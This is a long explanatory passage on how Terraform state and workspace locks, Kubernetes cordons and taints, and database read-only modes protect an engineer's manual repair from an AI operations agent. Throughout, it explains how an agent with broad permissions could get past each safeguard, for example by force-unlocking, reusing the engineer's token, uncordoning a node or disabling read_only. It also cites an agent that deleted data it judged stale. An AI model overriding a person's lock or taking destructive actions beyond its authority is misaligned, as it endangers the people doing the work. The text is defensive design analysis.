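Afterwards, Grigorev moved the state to S3, set up backups outside Terraform's control and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. The AWS setting is closer to a lockout than any state lock, because AWS checks it no matter which tool sends the deletion request. Grigorev points out that a command can still switch it off, and an agent with broad credentials could run that command.

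A brief web search found no documented case of an AI agent force-unlocking a state lock. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because companies don't publish most incidents and a forced unlock that did no damage would look like routine maintenance in the logs.

### The state lock during the database repair

The engineer correcting order records by hand isn't running Terraform, and neither is someone working in a cloud console, so neither of them holds a state lock. When the agent reapplies the database's standard configuration, the state is unlocked and Terraform goes ahead.

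Terraform manages the database server and its settings but normally not the rows in its tables, so an apply would not directly undo the engineer's corrections. It could still restart the server while the engineer was making them. If the engineer had changed a setting in the console to make the repair possible, an apply might change it back, because the team's configuration files would still contain the old value.

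The engineer could hold the lock for longer by starting an interactive apply and leaving its confirmation prompt unanswered for the whole repair. Terraform takes the lock before working out the changes and keeps it while waiting for someone to type "yes". In the meantime, the lock would block the agent's ordinary commands, which the engineer could confirm by running a plan with the agent's credentials. This workaround is awkward because an absent-minded "yes" would start the change the engineer was trying to prevent.

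It would also leave the agent able to make changes outside Terraform. Even within Terraform, the lock applies to a single state file, and large teams often have many. The path in the Ministry of Justice's example appears to cover only the network for one cluster. If the shop's network and database have separate state files, the agent could change a firewall rule and cut the engineer off without being blocked by the lock.

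The lock record also wouldn't include the reason for the lock. Twenty minutes into the repair, it would show the engineer's username, the laptop's name and an apply that began 20 minutes earlier. Terraform has no command-line option for adding a note such as "repairing order records, do not unlock". An agent whose job is to restore service could easily mistake the lock for one left behind by a crashed run, and the refusal message would include the ID it needed to clear the lock. For a lock that lasts longer than one command, the engineer would need something like the workspace locks in HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service.

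## Workspace locks that record an owner

HCP Terraform is a hosted service, and Terraform Enterprise is a version of it that companies install on their own servers. Both divide infrastructure into workspaces, each of which holds the state, variables, settings and run history for one set of infrastructure. In remote mode, the service also performs the runs itself on temporary virtual machines, so it can block a run before it starts.

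An engineer can lock a workspace by hand, from a menu or through the API, and leave it locked for a whole repair. The engineer can also give a reason, such as "repairing order records by hand, ask me before unlocking", though according to HashiCorp's *Workspaces API reference* this is optional and blank by default. The workspace's record then includes the reason and the account that placed the lock. The lock request has no field for the holder's name, so the service presumably takes it from the token sent with the request. That would make the name better evidence of who placed the lock than the "Who" field in an S3 lock.

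### What the lock stops

According to HashiCorp's *Workspace settings*, a locked workspace blocks every apply and many kinds of plan, whether requested through the web page, the command line, the API or an automated system. Plan-only runs still work because they can't change the infrastructure or the state. On HCP Terraform, people can also create a saved plan, but they can't apply it until someone removes the lock. The agent could therefore see what an apply would do to the database but couldn't run it.

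Unlike S3, HCP Terraform also accepts new state only from the user who holds the lock. This matters most in local mode, where Terraform runs on the user's machine and HCP Terraform only stores the state. An agent that skipped locking there could still change the infrastructure, because its own machine calls the cloud provider. HCP Terraform would reject only the state upload afterwards.

HashiCorp's *Manage and view runs* explains that nobody can manually lock a workspace while a run in progress holds it. If the agent has just started an apply, the engineer has to cancel it or wait for it to finish. The refusal is useful because the engineer learns, before touching the database, that a change is already under way.

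Runs that arrive after the workspace is locked stay "Pending" until someone unlocks it. If the agent requested an apply at 2:20 pm and the engineer unlocks the workspace at 3 pm, the agent's run can start at 3 pm. Some workspaces apply successful plans automatically, so before anyone reviews the run, it could undo a change the engineer made in the cloud console during the repair. The engineer should review the pending runs before removing the lock.

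The lock has no time limit, as far as HashiCorp's documentation shows. Runs resume only when a user unlocks the workspace.

### Who can release it

An ordinary unlock request works only for the user who placed the lock. The API returns a 409 response, the standard web code for a conflict, if another user holds the lock or if the workspace is already unlocked, so a program has to check the workspace to tell which. A 503 response means the service hasn't finished processing the latest state, and HashiCorp recommends retrying for a short time. Retrying after a 409 won't help while another user holds the lock.

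Only workspace administrators can force-unlock a workspace, and they can do so regardless of who holds the lock. Force-unlock is a separate request that requires only the workspace's ID, so an administrator doesn't have to give a reason or get a second person's approval. Anyone else who sends the request receives a 404, the same response as for a workspace that doesn't exist.

The four standard roles in HashiCorp's *Workspace permissions* build on one another:

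| Workspace role | Apply changes | Lock, and release one's own lock | Force-unlock another user's lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | No | No | No |
| Plan | No | No | No |
| Write | Yes | Yes | No |
| Admin | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the agent has its own account with the Write role, its applies wait while the engineer holds the lock. Its unlock request returns a 409 and the service refuses its force-unlock, so the lock stays until the engineer or an administrator removes it. If the agent has the Admin role, as in the running example, it can clear the lock with one request.

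HashiCorp's workspace lock is close to a personal lock with a master key. The machine lockout rule lets someone else remove a worker's lock under supervision if the worker is absent, whereas any workspace administrator can override HashiCorp's lock at any time, even when the holder is present.

The workspace lock is still much better than the S3 lock, because an agent can plan and apply changes in HCP Terraform without being able to remove other people's locks. HashiCorp describes Write as the role for people who do most of the day-to-day infrastructure work, so an operations agent should rarely need Admin.

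However, checking the agent's role on the workspace may not be enough. According to a HashiCorp support article, a team can also lock and unlock workspaces through an organisation-wide permission called "Manage all workspaces". The article also lists permission to manage run tasks as a minimum requirement for locking, but the role table gives that permission only to administrators. Because the two pages conflict, it would be sensible to test the lock with the agent's account.

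IBM's *Failed to unlock state* (IBM owns HashiCorp) describes another override, for Terraform Enterprise. The command-line force-unlock does not work on these workspaces and produces a confusing error about mismatched lock IDs, so users have to unlock through the web page or the API. If neither works, someone with administrator access to the Terraform Enterprise server can clear the lock there. An agent that maintains that server could therefore remove the engineer's lock, whatever the agent's workspace role.

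### An agent with the engineer's token

If the agent uses a token from the engineer's account, the service will probably treat its requests as the engineer's. This is an inference from how the API checks the lock's holder, since HashiCorp's documentation doesn't cover the case. The agent's ordinary unlock would then succeed without administrator permission, and someone reading the records would think the engineer had removed the lock. The agent could also upload new state without unlocking the workspace.

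This arrangement is quite likely in practice. HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server is now generally available* describes teams sharing one connection for their AI assistants, with each member using "their own Terraform tokens". HashiCorp's *TFC API call not Working Workspace Lock API* says that both user tokens and team tokens can place locks, so an engineer and an agent sharing a team token may also look like one holder.

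An engineer can check for this before starting. HashiCorp's connector for AI agents has a `whoami` tool that returns the username behind the agent's token and whether it belongs to a service account (an account for a program). If the username is the engineer's, the agent needs its own account before the lock can offer much protection.

### Unlock tools for AI agents

Many AI agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server presents a service to the agent as a list of tools, each with a written description. The agent relies largely on these descriptions to choose tools, so their wording affects what it does when it encounters a lock.

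One community-built connector, terraform-cloud-mcp, has separate tools for locking, unlocking and force-unlocking a workspace. Its *lock_workspace* page on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, recommends locking during maintenance or manual adjustments. According to the connector's documentation in Glama's *Workspace Tools*, the unlock tool works only on the user's own locks unless the user has administrator rights.

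The force-unlock tool has the most detailed warning. According to Glama's *force_unlock_workspace*, it is typically used when a run has orphaned a lock or the lock's holder is unavailable. The description warns that force-unlocking can be dangerous during active operations and that the agent should use the tool only when "certain it's safe to unlock".

These instructions are sensible, but like a tag, they depend on the agent's judgment. An engineer concentrating on a repair may not answer messages for half an hour, and an agent could reasonably conclude that the holder is unavailable. It could also be wrongly certain that a lock is stale. The connector's error table makes this mistake easier because its remedy for a locked workspace is to unlock it or use force-unlock. It doesn't suggest waiting, reading the reason or asking the holder. Glama's *unlock workspace* reviews the ordinary unlock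 tool and notes that the tool's description doesn't explain when to choose it over force-unlock.

The connector also makes the force-unlock tool available by default. Its code, as excerpted by Glama, registers force-unlock as an ordinary write tool, which is available unless someone turns on read-only mode. Read-only mode is off by default, according to the settings listed on Glama. Deletion tools have a separate switch and are disabled by default.

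HashiCorp's own connector is more restrictive. The *Terraform MCP server reference* lists a force-unlock tool that requires workspace administrator permission and the setting `ENABLE_TF_OPERATIONS`, which is off by default. The same setting enables applying runs, so a team that turns it on to let its agent apply changes also enables force-unlock, unless it restricts the agent to a list of named tools. The reference lists no tool for placing a lock or for an ordinary unlock, so an agent that relies on this connector can override someone else's lock, given the permission, but cannot place its own.

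In a GitHub issue, a user at Aircall, a business phone company, asked HashiCorp to add a force-unlock tool for AI assistants because crashed runs left locks behind and operators had to leave their assistant to clear them. Aircall had already built its own service to give its assistant this one operation. HashiCorp's *How to unlock a workspace locked by a run* confirms that a cancelled or failed run can leave a workspace locked. The user wanted the tool to be off by default, with a warning that force-unlocking a workspace during an active run could leave the state inconsistent. The proposal did not discuss locks that a person had placed on purpose.

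Turning off a connector's force-unlock tool is like locking a start button. If the agent can also run commands and read the token, it can send the same request straight to HCP Terraform. HCP Terraform would then accept or refuse the request according to the token's role, so restricting the role is a much stronger control than restricting the connector.

### Atlantis and Spacelift

Atlantis runs Terraform from pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging. According to Atlantis' *Locking*, running a plan locks its directory and Terraform workspace until someone merges or closes the pull request or deletes the plan. Anyone who tries to plan the same directory and workspace from another pull request gets an error with a link to the first pull request. A lock can last for days while colleagues review a change.

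The lock belongs to the pull request, so it isn't a personal lock. An agent that could close the engineer's pull request could release the lock by doing so, perhaps while tidying up old pull requests. Atlantis also has a global lock on applies. If it can't reach the system that stores this lock, it sensibly refuses to apply anything until the connection is back.

Spacelift, a commercial service that runs Terraform and similar tools, comes closer to what the engineer needs. It groups infrastructure into stacks, and its *Create, delete, and lock stacks* describes a lock for "one person's exclusive use". Anyone who can write to a stack can lock it if nobody else has. While the stack is locked, only the lock's holder can start runs and tasks, and Spacelift turns off automatic deployment. The lock never expires, and only its holder or a Spacelift administrator can release it.

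The main advantage of Spacelift's lock over HCP Terraform's manual lock is that it blocks everyone except the holder, who can keep working. HCP Terraform's lock blocks all applies, including the engineer's. An engineer who needs to apply a change during the repair has to remove the lock, which gives the agent's waiting runs a chance to start. However, an agent with Spacelift administrator rights could still release Spacelift's lock.

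A lock for one person is awkward for a team sharing a review. In the Spacelift feature request *Stack locking doesn't support Atlantis-style apply before merge workflow*, a user wanted to stop several open pull requests from undoing each other's changes, but found that people could not make changes themselves when a pull request owned the lock. The engineer repairing a database, however, wants one person to have control.

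### Changes made outside the tool

HCP Terraform, Atlantis and Spacelift enforce these locks only on work that goes through them. Requests sent directly to the cloud provider's API bypass the locks, as they do Terraform's state locks. The tools' documentation doesn't state this explicitly, but it follows from the locks covering only runs, plans and, in HCP Terraform's case, state uploads.

During the database repair, a workspace lock would stop the agent from reapplying the standard configuration through HCP Terraform, unless the agent was an administrator. The lock would not block the cloud provider's API or direct logins to the database. The engineer is using some of these routes, so the lock doesn't interfere with the repair.

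A team could close part of this gap by giving the agent no cloud credentials of its own. In remote mode, HCP Terraform can keep the credentials in workspace variables marked as sensitive, which no user can view. The agent would then have to request cloud changes through a run, where the lock applies. But each lock covers only one workspace. If a second workspace has credentials for the same cloud account and the agent has Write access to it, the agent could still change the database, so the engineer would have to lock that workspace too.

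## Cordoning and draining Kubernetes nodes

The locks on Terraform and its hosted services cover changes made through those tools. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running applications across a cluster of machines called nodes, has a way to mark a node itself. Applications run in pods, which are groups of one or more programs that start and stop together. The scheduler chooses a node for each new pod, and the kubelet, a program on every node, starts the pod there. People and tools send requests to the API server, which checks their permissions and stores a record, or object, for every node and pod.

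Suppose the shop's database runs in a pod on node-7 and keeps its data on that machine's local disk. The engineer suspects the disk caused the corrupt order records and wants to keep other work off node-7 during the repair. The usual command for this is `kubectl cordon`.

### Cordon, drain and uncordon

Cordoning a node sets one field in its object, `unschedulable`, to true. Kubernetes then adds a taint to the node, as Red Hat's *Common Cordon Across Medik8s Remediators* describes. A taint repels pods that lack a matching toleration, a setting that tells the scheduler to ignore the taint. A cordon's taint has the effect "NoSchedule", which keeps new pods off the node but leaves running pods where they are. Uncordoning changes the field back and removes the taint.

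Draining empties a node, for example before someone replaces its memory. According to Harness' *Node drain*, a drain cordons the node and then evicts its pods through Kubernetes' Eviction API. An eviction is a request to remove a pod, and the API server refuses it if the removal would break the application's disruption budget, a rule such as "no more than half of these pods may be unavailable". If a controller (a program that keeps the cluster in its requested state) manages the evicted pod, the controller creates a replacement, which the scheduler normally places on another node.

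Disruption budgets apply only to evictions. How-To Geek's *Cordons and Drains* describes an option that makes the drain command delete pods directly, regardless of their budgets. If the engineer set a budget that allows no database pod to be unavailable, an ordinary drain by the agent would fail, but the agent could still delete the pod.

A successful drain can also leave pods behind. The sample log in Medik8s' *Node Maintenance Operator (NMO)* includes a warning that the drain is ignoring 12 DaemonSet pods. A DaemonSet runs a copy of a pod on every node, usually for networking, logging or monitoring. Kubernetes' *KEP-5683*, a proposal for reporting the progress of drains, cautions that after a drain completes, the node may still have pods and someone may still be able to create new ones there.

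### What still reaches a cordoned node

The scheduler checks for taints every time it places a pod, so a cordon is stronger than a warning tag. But the cordon only affects where the scheduler puts new pods, and a node can receive work in other ways.

Kubernetes can still schedule a pod on a cordoned node if the pod tolerates the cordon's taint. According to Kubernetes' *Taints and Tolerations*, DaemonSet pods tolerate it automatically, because otherwise a cordoned node could lose its networking or monitoring. Anyone who creates a pod can give it the same toleration, or a broader one that matches every taint.

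This can surprise experienced users. *Coredns pods are schedule on cordon node*, a forum post, describes a user who restarted CoreDNS, the service that looks up network names inside the cluster, by deleting its pods, only for some of the replacements to start on cordoned nodes. The most likely explanation is a broad toleration in CoreDNS's settings, although the post does not include those settings.

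A pod can also skip the scheduler if its creator writes a node's name into the pod's specification. Kubernetes then assigns the pod to that node despite any NoSchedule taint. If the node has a NoExecute taint, the kubelet ejects pods that don't tolerate it, even if they bypassed the scheduler. But NoExecute also evicts pods that are already running, so the engineer would shut down the database while trying to repair it unless the database pod tolerated the taint.

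A cordon has no effect on commands run on the machine. An agent that can log in to node-7 can stop the database process, delete its files or reboot the machine. The database also keeps accepting connections over the network, so the agent can change the order tables without using Kubernetes.

Finally, an administrator can delete the node's object. A new object for the same node should start without the cordon, since the `unschedulable` field was part of the old one. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, warns customers that taints are lost this way if its automation deletes a node's object and creates a new one.

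### One field and no holder

The `unschedulable` field contains only true or false, so it can't record who cordoned a node or why. Cordoning and uncordoning both change this field, and both require permission to change node objects. Kubernetes' standard permissions apply to whole objects, so a team can't use them to let an agent cordon nodes without also letting it uncordon them. An admission policy, an extra rule that the API server applies to requests, could allow cordoning but block uncordoning.

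The missing name can cause trouble even when everyone means well. Suppose the agent has to install a security update on node-7 during the repair, and its procedure is to cordon the node, install the update and uncordon it.

| Time | What happens | `unschedulable` on node-7 |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The engineer cordons node-7 and starts examining the disk | True |
| 14:10 | The agent cordons node-7 and starts the update | True |
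| 14:25 | The agent finishes the update and uncordons node-7 | False |
| 14:26 | The scheduler places a large reporting job on node-7 while the engineer is still working | False |

The agent has only cleaned up after itself. At 14:10, the command reports that the node is already cordoned, but it still succeeds, so a script that checks only for success would continue.

A single true-or-false field can't represent two locks because it has the same value whether one party or both need the node closed. The correct result at 14:25 is true because the engineer is still at work, but it would be false if only the agent had cordoned node-7. Kubernetes receives the same command and has the same stored value in both cases, so it can't produce different results.

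A counter would solve this case. Two cordons would bring it to 2, the agent's uncordon would reduce it to 1, and the node would stay closed. But if the agent lost its connection and repeated the uncordon, the counter could fall to 0 while the engineer was still working. A list of holders, like a factory crew's shared lockbox, would be safer because removing the agent's name twice would still leave the engineer's.

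Red Hat's *Machine-config controller should actively manage cordon while draining* describes such a conflict in OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes. In August 2025, three nodes in one cluster raised alerts because an OpenShift controller couldn't finish draining them. The nodes were no longer cordoned, so the scheduler kept placing new pods on them faster than the controller could evict them.

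Red Hat could not establish who or what had uncordoned the nodes, because the available logs began two days after the alerts. Red Hat changed the controller to cordon a node again if something else uncordons it during a drain. This helps the drain finish, but the scheduler may place pods on the node before the controller reacts. The protection also ends with the drain. While the drain is running, the controller may also cordon a node again moments after an engineer deliberately uncordons it.

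### Automation that uncordons nodes

In many clusters, software routinely uncordons nodes. *SIGMA* (2025) describes an AI training platform that cordons faulty nodes without waiting for a person. After the repair, it runs validation tests and removes the cordon if the node passes. This is reasonable when the platform placed the cordon itself, but a hardware test can't establish whether an engineer has finished with the node.

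Some operators first check where a cordon came from. NVIDIA's *Runbook* for its NVSentinel fault-detection tool has the operator start by searching for cordoned nodes with the tool's own annotation, a note attached to a Kubernetes object. If there are none, another system cordoned the nodes, and the runbook tells the operator not to continue. This is a good habit for an agent to copy, but like a tag, it protects the engineer only if the agent follows it every time.

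CoreWeave's service can remove a customer's plain cordon automatically. Its automation also uses the `unschedulable` field, and may clear the cordon when the problems it tracks on the node are gone. Nodes also uncordon themselves when they start up, so a plain cordon does not survive a reboot.

CoreWeave recommends its own cordon command, which records a reason and a message and marks the cordon as deliberate, so the automation leaves it in place. The mark clears when the node reboots. CoreWeave tells customers not to write its "cordon reason" annotation by hand, because this doesn't cordon the node and can cause the automation to uncordon it.

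People also forget to remove cordons. In iximiuz Labs' training exercise *The morning after NotReady*, an on-call engineer cordons a failing node at about 3 am, adds a taint, fixes the fault and goes back to bed. At 9 am the node is healthy, but half the cluster's capacity is still unavailable and pods are waiting to be scheduled. The student has to clean up. Node-7's cordon could look forgotten to an agent during the database repair, because the node is healthy and the cordon is unexplained.

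### A separate taint for each holder

Kubernetes taints are a better way to represent two locks. A node can have several taints, and the scheduler keeps a pod off the node unless the pod tolerates every NoSchedule taint. The engineer could add a NoSchedule taint with the key `example.com/order-repair`, and the agent could add another with the key `example.com/security-update`. When the agent removed its taint at 14:25, the engineer's would remain and the reporting job would run on another node.

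CoreWeave recommends a taint of this kind for long-term isolation. Its automation leaves the taint alone as long as the customer chooses a key that CoreWeave's settings don't manage. The taint also survives reboots as long as the Node object exists.

Red Hat plans a similar change for Medik8s, a project that makes tools for repairing unhealthy Kubernetes nodes. One of these tools adds its own taint and also sets the shared `unschedulable` field. Under the plan, that tool would stop using the shared field, and each tool covered would have its own NoSchedule taint. One tool's cleanup would then be less likely to remove another's protection.

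A taint can have a value as well as a key, so the engineer could put a username in the value. The API server doesn't check that this name matches the account that sent the request, and anyone with permission to change the node can remove every taint on it. Separate taints would prevent the accident in the table, because the agent would remove only the taint it had added, but an agent that decided the engineer's taint was stale could still delete it.

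### The proposal to build maintenance into Kubernetes

Kubernetes developers have discussed a shared way to manage maintenance for several years. In a June 2024 mailing-list discussion of Kubernetes Enhancement Proposal 4212 (KEP-4212), Declarative Node Maintenance, a contributor named Tim wrote that tools had no firm convention for marking that they were draining a node, and even less of one for explaining why. Under the proposal, a person would declare that a node needed maintenance and Kubernetes would manage the process, so the person wouldn't have to run a drain command and watch it finish.

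Many groups had built their own solutions, so the need was fairly clear. Kubernetes' *WG Node Lifecycle Charter*, which set up a working group on the problem, lists 15 projects that deal with similar issues or could benefit from the group's work, in addition to companies' internal tools. *Improving Pod Disruption and Node Lifecycle*, a KubeCon Europe 2026 presentation by Sweet, Krepinsky and Hallisey, described these tools as fragmented, with no standard way to build one.

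KEP-4212 nevertheless closed in January 2026. Křepinský (2026), in *The Future of Declarative Node Maintenance*, gave three reasons. The developers found it hard to decide whether a maintenance request should apply to one node, a set of nodes, particular devices or part of the network layout. They also struggled to agree on which pods to evict and in what order. And existing maintenance systems differed so much that a fixed sequence of stages would have suited some and constrained others.

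Whoever places a lockout also has to decide what it covers. On node-7, the engineer might need to protect the whole machine, only its suspect disk, or the database pod wherever it runs. A lock on one of these may not protect the others.

Křepinský announced a replacement, Specialised Lifecycle Management, meant to give maintenance tools, applications and cloud providers a general way to coordinate. Its first version won't support node maintenance as proposed in KEP-4212, because the developers want to build the basic parts first. The earlier work also led to a separate proposal, the EvictionRequest API, for removing pods.

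Kubernetes is therefore unlikely to have an ownership system soon. Kubernetes 1.37 introduced standard status conditions for reporting maintenance, but Kubernetes' *Node lifecycle conditions* states that they do not provide exclusive ownership, locking or handoff. Kubernetes (2026) said when announcing them that longer-term coordination "may require explicit ownership, locking" and perhaps a dedicated API.

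### Maintenance leases

Some add-on tools record a holder. The Node Maintenance Operator from Medik8s adds a new type of object, NodeMaintenance, to a cluster. The operator cordons and drains node-7 when someone creates a NodeMaintenance object for it, and uncordons the node when someone deletes the object. The object includes a reason, which is an improvement on a plain cordon. However, draining would be wrong for the engineer because it would evict the database.

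The Medik8s tools coordinate through Kubernetes Lease objects, small records that include the name of the current holder. Red Hat's *[NMO] Controller not aware of node lease updates* describes a July 2025 test in which a health-check tool held the lease on a node it was repairing. A tester then created a NodeMaintenance object for that node. The maintenance operator could not take the lease and reported an error that named the health-check tool as the owner.

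This is close to what the two-actor example needs, because the lease names one holder and the other tool has to wait. The test also exposed a bug. In about half of the runs, the maintenance operator failed to detect that the health-check tool had released the lease, so the maintenance never started.

The lease restrains only tools that check it. The API server stores the lease but doesn't check it when someone uncordons a node or deletes a pod, so `kubectl uncordon` still works while another party holds the lease. A Red Hat planning document for a similar OpenShift feature reflects this limit by including a task to find the components that cause disruption and update them "to require the lease first". An operations agent would need the same update, and even then it could bypass the check by running ordinary Kubernetes commands.

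The lease in Red Hat's test also named a program as its holder. If the engineer and the agent both requested maintenance through the same operator, the operator's name alone would not show who made each request. The instructions for creating a NodeMaintenance object in OKD, the community version of OpenShift, include first logging in with cluster-administrator privileges. An agent with those privileges could delete the engineer's object, and the operator would then uncordon the node as designed.

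Kured, short for Kubernetes Reboot Daemon, runs on each node and checks whether the operating system needs a reboot, typically after an update. It uses a lock to allow only one node to reboot at a time, according to SUSE Package Hub's *kured*. The lock is an annotation that records which node is rebooting. Kured cordons and drains the node before the reboot and uncordons it afterwards.

An administrator can take this lock by hand to stop kured from rebooting any node. This would be useful during the database repair, when an automatic reboot of node-7 could interrupt the engineer. The example in Kured's *Operation* names the holder "manual", so two people who copied it would leave identical locks, and either could release the other's by mistake.

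Kured's lock doesn't expire by default, according to openSUSE's *kured*, but teams can set an expiry time so a node that dies during a reboot doesn't block the others forever. Anyone with permission to edit the annotation can remove the lock with one command, which kured's documentation suggests doing when a node has failed permanently. The lock applies only to reboots by kured, so the agent could still restart node-7 through the cloud provider or from a command line on the machine.

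### AI agents and cordoned nodes

A limited search found no published test or incident report on how an AI operations agent behaves when a person has cordoned a node. Benchmarks for such agents, such as AIOpsLab, ITBench and *SREGym* (2026), contain many simulated failures, so one of them may include a cordon. But how agents respond to cordons does not appear to be an established research topic.

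*SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark closely related to *SREGym*, runs an agent through a long series of incidents and counts the actions it takes outside the affected part of the system. It also records attempts at forbidden operations, such as reading protected secrets or deleting the area of the cluster that contains the benchmark. A tester could add "uncordon a node that a person has reserved" to the forbidden list and compare how often agents attempt it when they see only the cordon and when they also see a written reason.

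*Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal (2026)* gives some idea of how an agent might respond when a node does not accept new pods. It describes an AI agent that maintains Elasticsearch, a search database. In one incident, the database had been down for 18 hours and 9 of its 15 pods could not be placed on any node. Kubernetes reported that two nodes were short of disk space. The agent ran commands on those nodes, found about 347 GB of data from Cassandra, another database, judged the data stale and deleted it. All 15 pods were running within minutes.

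The agent then deleted and recreated 109 search indexes for which it could find no valid copy of the data. The paper presents the recovery as a success, which it was if the agent was right about the data. This is the paper's account of its own system, though, and the incident involved no cordon. A cordon on the two machines would not have blocked the deletions, because the agent made them from the machines' own command lines. If an engineer had stopped Cassandra to repair it, the files might have looked just as stale.

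An agent could also run into the engineer's cordon by accident. Suppose it responds to the alert about missing orders by deleting the database pod, a common way to restart an application. Kubernetes creates a replacement, but the data is on node-7's disk, so the new pod can run only on node-7. The cordon prevents Kubernetes from scheduling the pod there, so the database stays down.

The agent would then find a pod waiting for a node and a message that the node is unschedulable, with no name or reason attached. The cordon would have failed to prevent the restart and would now be prolonging the interruption, so uncordoning node-7 would look like the obvious repair.

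## Read-only and maintenance modes in databases

A cordon on node-7 leaves the database there open to anyone who can connect to it. The database has its own ways of refusing changes, and they act much closer to the order tables. "Read-only" can mean any of four arrangements:

1. **A session default.** Each connection starts out read-only, and the server refuses writes until the client asks for a read-write transaction. The client can lift the restriction itself.
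2. **A server-wide setting.** The server checks it on every write, whichever connection the write comes from, but exempts certain accounts, usually administrators.
3. **A state of the database itself.** A standby replica (a copy that follows the main database), or a database that someone has marked read-only, accepts no client's writes, whatever the client's permissions.
4. **A login without write permission.** The database is open for writing, but its authorisation check refuses this account's attempts.

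The engineer needs to write to the order tables while the agent is prevented from doing so. Locking everyone out of the database would also block the repair, and a read-only session default would stop the agent only if the agent didn't change it. A server-wide setting or a restricted login could work, depending on the agent's permissions.

### PostgreSQL

In PostgreSQL, new transactions cannot change ordinary tables while the session default `default_transaction_read_only` is on. Postgres Weekly's *"Read-Only" Mode for PostgreSQL* suggests turning it on for the whole server during a move or an upgrade, or while an administrator inspects a system in trouble.

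PostgreSQL's `default_transaction_read_only` setting affects every connection until a client changes it. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, a client can override the default for a single transaction. *default_transaction_read_only*, a page in postgresqlco.nf's guide to PostgreSQL settings, calls it "not really a security setting" because anyone can revoke it in their own session. It still helps prevent accidents, since a script that never touches the setting will fail at its first write. An AI agent is more likely than a script to read the error and look up how to get past it.

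An administrator can also apply the default to one account. The agent's account would then appear read-only, but the agent could still turn the setting off.

A standby server is much stricter. It continuously replays the main server's changes and rejects all other writes, even from a superuser, PostgreSQL's most powerful kind of account, until someone promotes it to a main server. A standby is a good place for the agent to run queries during the repair, but it doesn't protect the original order tables, which are on the main server and still accept writes.

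Software can't rely on the session's read-only default to identify a standby. Lane (2021), in *Mark default_transaction_read_only as GUC_REPORT*, made PostgreSQL report this default to clients when they connect, and noted that clients must also check whether the server is a standby.

Table permissions are a separate control. PostgreSQL lets an ordinary account change a table only if it owns the table or has permission to write to it, and no session setting overrides this rule. Superusers skip the check, so it would not affect the agent in the running example. PostgreSQL records which role granted a permission, but it has no record of a permission that nobody granted. If the server refused the agent's write, the permissions would therefore not identify the engineer.

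### MySQL

Percona's *MySQL 101* explains that MySQL's server-wide `read_only` setting blocks writes from all accounts except those with the SUPER privilege, and that teams mostly use it to prevent accidental updates to replicas. Newer versions also exempt accounts with the narrower CONNECTION_ADMIN privilege.

The exemption is a problem because people often log in as administrators when something needs fixing. MySQL therefore has a stricter setting, `super_read_only`, which also applies to administrators. That setting would also block the engineer's corrections.

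Neither `read_only` nor `super_read_only` would stop an agent with SUPER for long. According to the *MySQL 9.6 Reference Manual*, published by MySQL's owner, Oracle, changing a server-wide variable normally requires either SUPER, which is now deprecated, or SYSTEM_VARIABLES_ADMIN. The agent could write to the database despite `read_only`, perhaps without noticing it was on, and could turn off `super_read_only` with one command. Turning off `read_only` also turns off `super_read_only`, so an agent following an old runbook could remove both by accident.

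The result is much better if the agent has none of these privileges. The engineer could turn on `read_only` and keep working under an exempt account while MySQL refused the agent's writes, which is the selective block the repair needs. MariaDB's *READ_ONLY ADMIN Privilege* describes a dedicated permission to write while `read_only` is on, which MariaDB, a fork of MySQL, split off from SUPER in version 10.5. The privilege also allows changes to some server variables, including `read_only` itself, so the engineer should have it and the agent should not.

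MySQL is unusual in recording who last changed a setting. Since version 8.0, a diagnostic table has listed the account, host and time of the change. The error message for a refused write doesn't include the engineer's name, but an agent could find it in that table.

A change to `read_only` on a running server also lasts only until the next restart, unless someone saves it to the server's configuration. The engineer expects to restart the database once or twice, so an unsaved setting would be lost partway through the repair.

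### SQL Server

Microsoft's *ALTER DATABASE SET options (Transact-SQL)* describes two settings for SQL Server databases. One makes a database READ_ONLY or READ_WRITE. The other controls who may connect, with the options MULTI_USER, RESTRICTED_USER and SINGLE_USER. Each setting applies to one database without affecting others on the same server.

When a database is set to READ_ONLY, even a server administrator can't write to it until someone changes it back. RESTRICTED_USER limits who can connect. According to the manual for SQL Manager, a commercial administration tool, it admits only members of three powerful roles, but any number of them can connect. Larsen points out in *Quickly Restricting Database Access* that this "will not keep everyone out". An agent in one of those roles could connect and work alongside an engineer doing maintenance.

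Changing either switch requires ALTER permission on the database. Members of the three roles normally have it, so nearly everyone who can get past RESTRICTED_USER can also turn it off. SQL Server's list of databases includes the current mode but not who set it or why.

### Oracle

Oracle Database has a restricted mode in which only users with the RESTRICTED SESSION privilege can log in, according to *ALTER SYSTEM* in Oracle's version 12.2 manual. Turning the mode on or off requires the broader ALTER SYSTEM privilege. The manual doesn't require the same person to turn it on and off.

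Restricting the database doesn't end existing sessions, so if the agent connected at 1:55 pm and the engineer restricted the database at 2 pm, the agent could keep issuing commands. Oracle's *Altering Database Availability* recommends considering whether to end all current sessions after turning the mode on. On a cluster, the restriction covers only one instance (one of the servers running the database), so users can still connect through the others. Shutting down or restarting the database also clears the setting.

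Restricted mode may block a remote agent. *Restricting Access to an Instance at Startup*, a blog's copy of Oracle's instructions, adds that administrators can't reach a restricted instance through the usual network listener and must log in from the machine it runs on. An agent that worked only over the network would be locked out even with administrator privileges, while the engineer could still work from the machine. AWS's *Enabling and disabling restricted sessions* says that on Amazon's managed service the same procedure turns the mode on and off, so an agent with permission to run it could restore its own access.

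Oracle's less familiar "quiesce" command suits the repair better. It prevents every user except SYS and SYSTEM, two built-in administrator accounts, from starting a new query or transaction, and it waits for other users' running transactions to end before it finishes. This gives the engineer a better check than most software locks do, because the command would not return if the agent were halfway through a change.

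An agent with its own account would have to wait, even if that account had broad permissions. But if the agent could log in as SYS or SYSTEM, the database could not distinguish it from the engineer. Oracle also lets a different session end the quiesced state. The feature works only if Oracle's resource manager has been running continuously since the database started, so the team has to prepare for it.

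An Oracle administrator can also open the whole database read-only, but read-write is the default, so a routine restart would normally reopen it for changes. Yousefzadeh's *Read-Only Session in Oracle 23ai* demonstrates a newer `read_only` setting that applies to only one session. Oracle rejected an attempt to set it for the whole system.

### MongoDB

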